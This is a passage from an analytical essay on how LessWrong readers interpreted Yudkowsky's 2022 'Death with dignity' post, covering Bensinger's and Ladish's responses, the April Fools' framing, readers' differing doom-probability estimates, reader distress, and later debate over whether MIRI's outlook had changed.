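Bensinger's endorsed comment was in effect the statement the critic had asked for. He explained that MIRI researchers form their own view of the problem and don't need Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval to choose a direction. In another thread he posted a chart of the five survey answers to show how much his colleagues disagreed.

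By Bensinger's account, readers were nearly right to take the post as the outlook of MIRI's leaders, but wrong to take it as the opinion of everyone who worked there.

### Dignity taken for surrender

"Death with dignity" normally refers to a dying patient who accepts the end, and many readers understood it that way. A newcomer to LessWrong asked whether AI would destroy the planet with "no hope for survival", and why everyone there agreed. A reply explained that they did not, and that some people vote for a post because it helps the discussion. The critic who wanted an official statement read the post as an attempt to prevent panic and help people accept a catastrophe that Yudkowsky presumed inevitable. Yudkowsky had explicitly rejected that interpretation in the post.

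Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, understood the definition but still objected to the phrase. He reported that a web search for it mainly returned pages about terminally ill people ending their lives. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. A player who only tries to limit the damage from such a position almost always loses. Ladish said his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He recognized that people might take his version as permission to bet on a comforting but unlikely scheme, which Yudkowsky had warned against. He answered that a player with no real outs must spend the time looking for some.

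In his objection, Ladish distinguished the odds of survival from a person's attitude toward them, which the phrase combines. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed. Readers who missed the distinction could wrongly infer from the poor odds that MIRI had stopped trying, or from the resigned tone that the odds had recently fallen sharply.

In 2023 people were still arguing about whether MIRI had given up. A MIRI employee objected that critics were confusing "we don't know what to do" with knowing what to do and refusing to do it. Research on agent foundations had continued with some interruptions, and at least one other team had worked continuously since 2017. But MIRI staff conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares would both have said in 2020 that they spent part of each working day on a technical research agenda, and that neither would have said so in 2023. The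 critics had noticed a real change in how the two leaders worked, but saying they had given up implied that they no longer cared about the result.

In the same dispute, someone at MIRI wrote that people who thought it had given up probably misunderstood "how doomy we already were in 2017". This supports the disclosure account and dates the pessimism to 2017 or earlier. But the comment is a colleague's recollection, written in MIRI's defence, and it gives no number, so we can't tell whether "doomy" meant a 20% chance of survival or a 2% chance.

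### The April Fools' date

The post's sixth and last exchange supports reading it as a joke, which would make it neither an update nor a disclosure. An imagined questioner asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky says it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. A reader who takes this answer literally will conclude that matters were not yet that desperate.

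Bensinger said that, as far as he knew, only two parts of the post were jokes, the title and this sixth answer. The title was a joke because a strategy of dying with dignity sounds comical and makes little sense, and the answer was a joke because it half pretends that the rest of the post is a joke. He described the post as an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, no more exaggerated than Yudkowsky's usual posts, and denied that it was a preview of anything.

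Bensinger's explanation was fairly intricate, and the reader he addressed it to replied that if this was his best guess, other people's confusion was no surprise. Some readers thought Yudkowsky had chosen the date out of kindness, to give anyone who could not bear the message a way to disbelieve it. The critic who had voted against the post suspected that Yudkowsky wanted "plausible deniability" for extreme claims with little support. Others wondered whether he was seriously pessimistic but exaggerating for the occasion.

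At the end of his essay, Ladish briefly addressed whether the April Fools' post was serious. He had heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year, and he pointed to the conversations of late 2021, where the talk of dignity first appeared. The June post settles the matter, since it makes the same case at greater length and without the joke. But in the two months between the posts, readers who had missed the 2021 transcripts had some reason to doubt that Yudkowsky meant what he wrote. One person who otherwise defended the phrase later agreed that Yudkowsky should not have framed the post as an April Fools' piece.

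### What readers made of 0%

The phrase "from 0% to 0%" left even careful readers unsure how pessimistic Yudkowsky was. One reader, who understood that the chance could not literally be zero, said he had no idea whether it was closer to 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Readers and reporters supplied their own figures.

| Figure | Where | Survival probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of extinction | TIME, 2023 | 1% | −6.6 bits |
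| 99.99% chance of doom | Discussion of Garfinkel's essay | 0.01% | −13.3 bits |
| One in 100,000 | Question on LessWrong | 0.001% | −16.6 bits |
| 99.9999% chance of extinction | Comment on LessWrong | 0.0001% | −19.9 bits |
| One in a billion | Question on LessWrong | 0.0000001% | −29.9 bits |

The first and last rows are more than 23 bits apart, over three times the distance from 50% to 1%. Two readers could agree about what Yudkowsky used to believe and still disagree widely about how far he had moved. One defender of the post called one in a billion a crazy estimate and would not have believed Yudkowsky if he had given it. The defender also thought one in 100,000 was far too low, but could imagine someone sincerely believing it.

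In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a participant used such a guess to compare charities, attributing to Yudkowsky a 99.99% chance of doom. Preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't end it anyway, so on these odds the work is worth 10,000 times less than it would be without that danger. With a 1% chance of survival, it is worth 100 times less. A joke about rounding could therefore lead a donor to misjudge the value of this work by a factor of 100.

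### Distress and deference

The posts frightened some readers. One wrote that the April post had brought them to tears and asked how to live with the idea that humanity was doomed. Another said that it had caused them serious mental health problems for a few months, and that they still recoiled at the word "dignity" in Soares's later writing. A defender of the phrase apologised and assumed that Yudkowsky had not expected such an impact, because he had used the same terminology in a widely read text the previous November. The defender also suggested that somebody explain how to make a web browser replace the word with a sillier one.

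The reactions show that Yudkowsky had reason for his old rule against panicking people. They also suggest that few of these readers had noticed the same message in the 2021 transcript.

Garfinkel wrote most of his critical essay after the April post. He said he wrote it because he thought a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be, partly from deferring to a few prominent thinkers. He worried most about newcomers who did not know how widely opinions varied. He argued that excessive estimates of doom could lead people to neglect other dangers, make the community anxious and harm its reputation. His own estimate of the risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

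Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky "has now begun to publicly express" the view that doom is virtually certain, which leaves open how long Yudkowsky had held it. In a footnote, Garfinkel observed that people find it easier to take a strange claim seriously when the speaker admits a lot of uncertainty, though he thought nobody should misrepresent their level of concern for that reason. This gives people an incentive to sound less worried than they are, and Garfinkel, as a critic, had no interest in excusing MIRI by pointing it out. The incentive makes it more plausible that the 2022 statements disclosed a longstanding view, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky had softened his earlier statements because of it.

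### What the readers got right

The best argument for the confused readers came from one who complained to Bensinger that MIRI's leaders had not explained "how their model changed from before". Bensinger suspected a double standard, in which people who announce a high probability of doom must justify themselves more thoroughly than people who announce a low one. The reader denied asking for a special defence of high estimates and said that a change in an estimate needed an explanation.

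The reader also said that MIRI could have saved itself a lot of trouble by publicly stating several of the points in Bensinger's comment in the preceding months. Bensinger admitted that MIRI was overdue for a post collecting them. In 2024, MIRI published a full account of its change of strategy, which describes its write-ups from the earlier period as setting out "background views" and uses Yudkowsky's words from late 2021 to illustrate how dire the situation looked. That label fits the arguments, but it fits the odds less well because readers could not have found the odds in MIRI's earlier publications.

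Readers who inferred that Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic were right, because the April post says that survival had once seemed closer to 50%, but many of them put the change in the wrong year. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that his estimate fell by one bit a year from the end of 2015. A reader who last had a good idea of his views at the end of 2017 would have thought he gave humanity a 20% chance, and would have learned of four years of decline all at once in April 2022. A reader who had seen the September 2021 chat when it came out would have noticed hardly any change. MIRI's staff had watched the decline as it happened, so they could sincerely say that little was new.

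Yudkowsky could have prevented much of the confusion by adding a year to his sentence about 50%. Without one, readers had to guess whether he meant 2012 or 2020, and the word "new" in the title made the later date seem more likely.

### Assessments from 2025

Three years later, people on LessWrong were still arguing about what had changed. One commenter thought the main difference was that MIRI had been much more willing before 2022 "to play along with AI companies and EAs" (effective altruists), and was much more willing to criticise them openly afterwards. On this view, MIRI mostly changed how it behaved, which fits the claim that its leaders had become blunter about opinions they already held. But the commenter was comparing MIRI's behaviour in the two periods, not its estimates, and allowed that there were other differences. The 2022 date is also approximate, because the open criticism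 began before the April post. Yudkowsky had been scathing about OpenAI and most alignment research in the September 2021 chat.

Another participant complained that MIRI had changed course when it should have examined in public why it had once thought cooperation would work. This critic argued that, by Yudkowsky's own account, the movement he had done so much to popularise had helped to produce OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considered a catastrophe, and had paid for a profession whose work he mostly despised. Somebody suggested that the April post was meant to provoke such rethinking. The critic found this a strange purpose for a post by MIRI's founder, who had made many of its key decisions and long favoured secrecy. One reader nonetheless reported that the post had made them stop believing that MIRI had a plan to solve the problem and conclude that they would have to take responsibility for it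 themselves.
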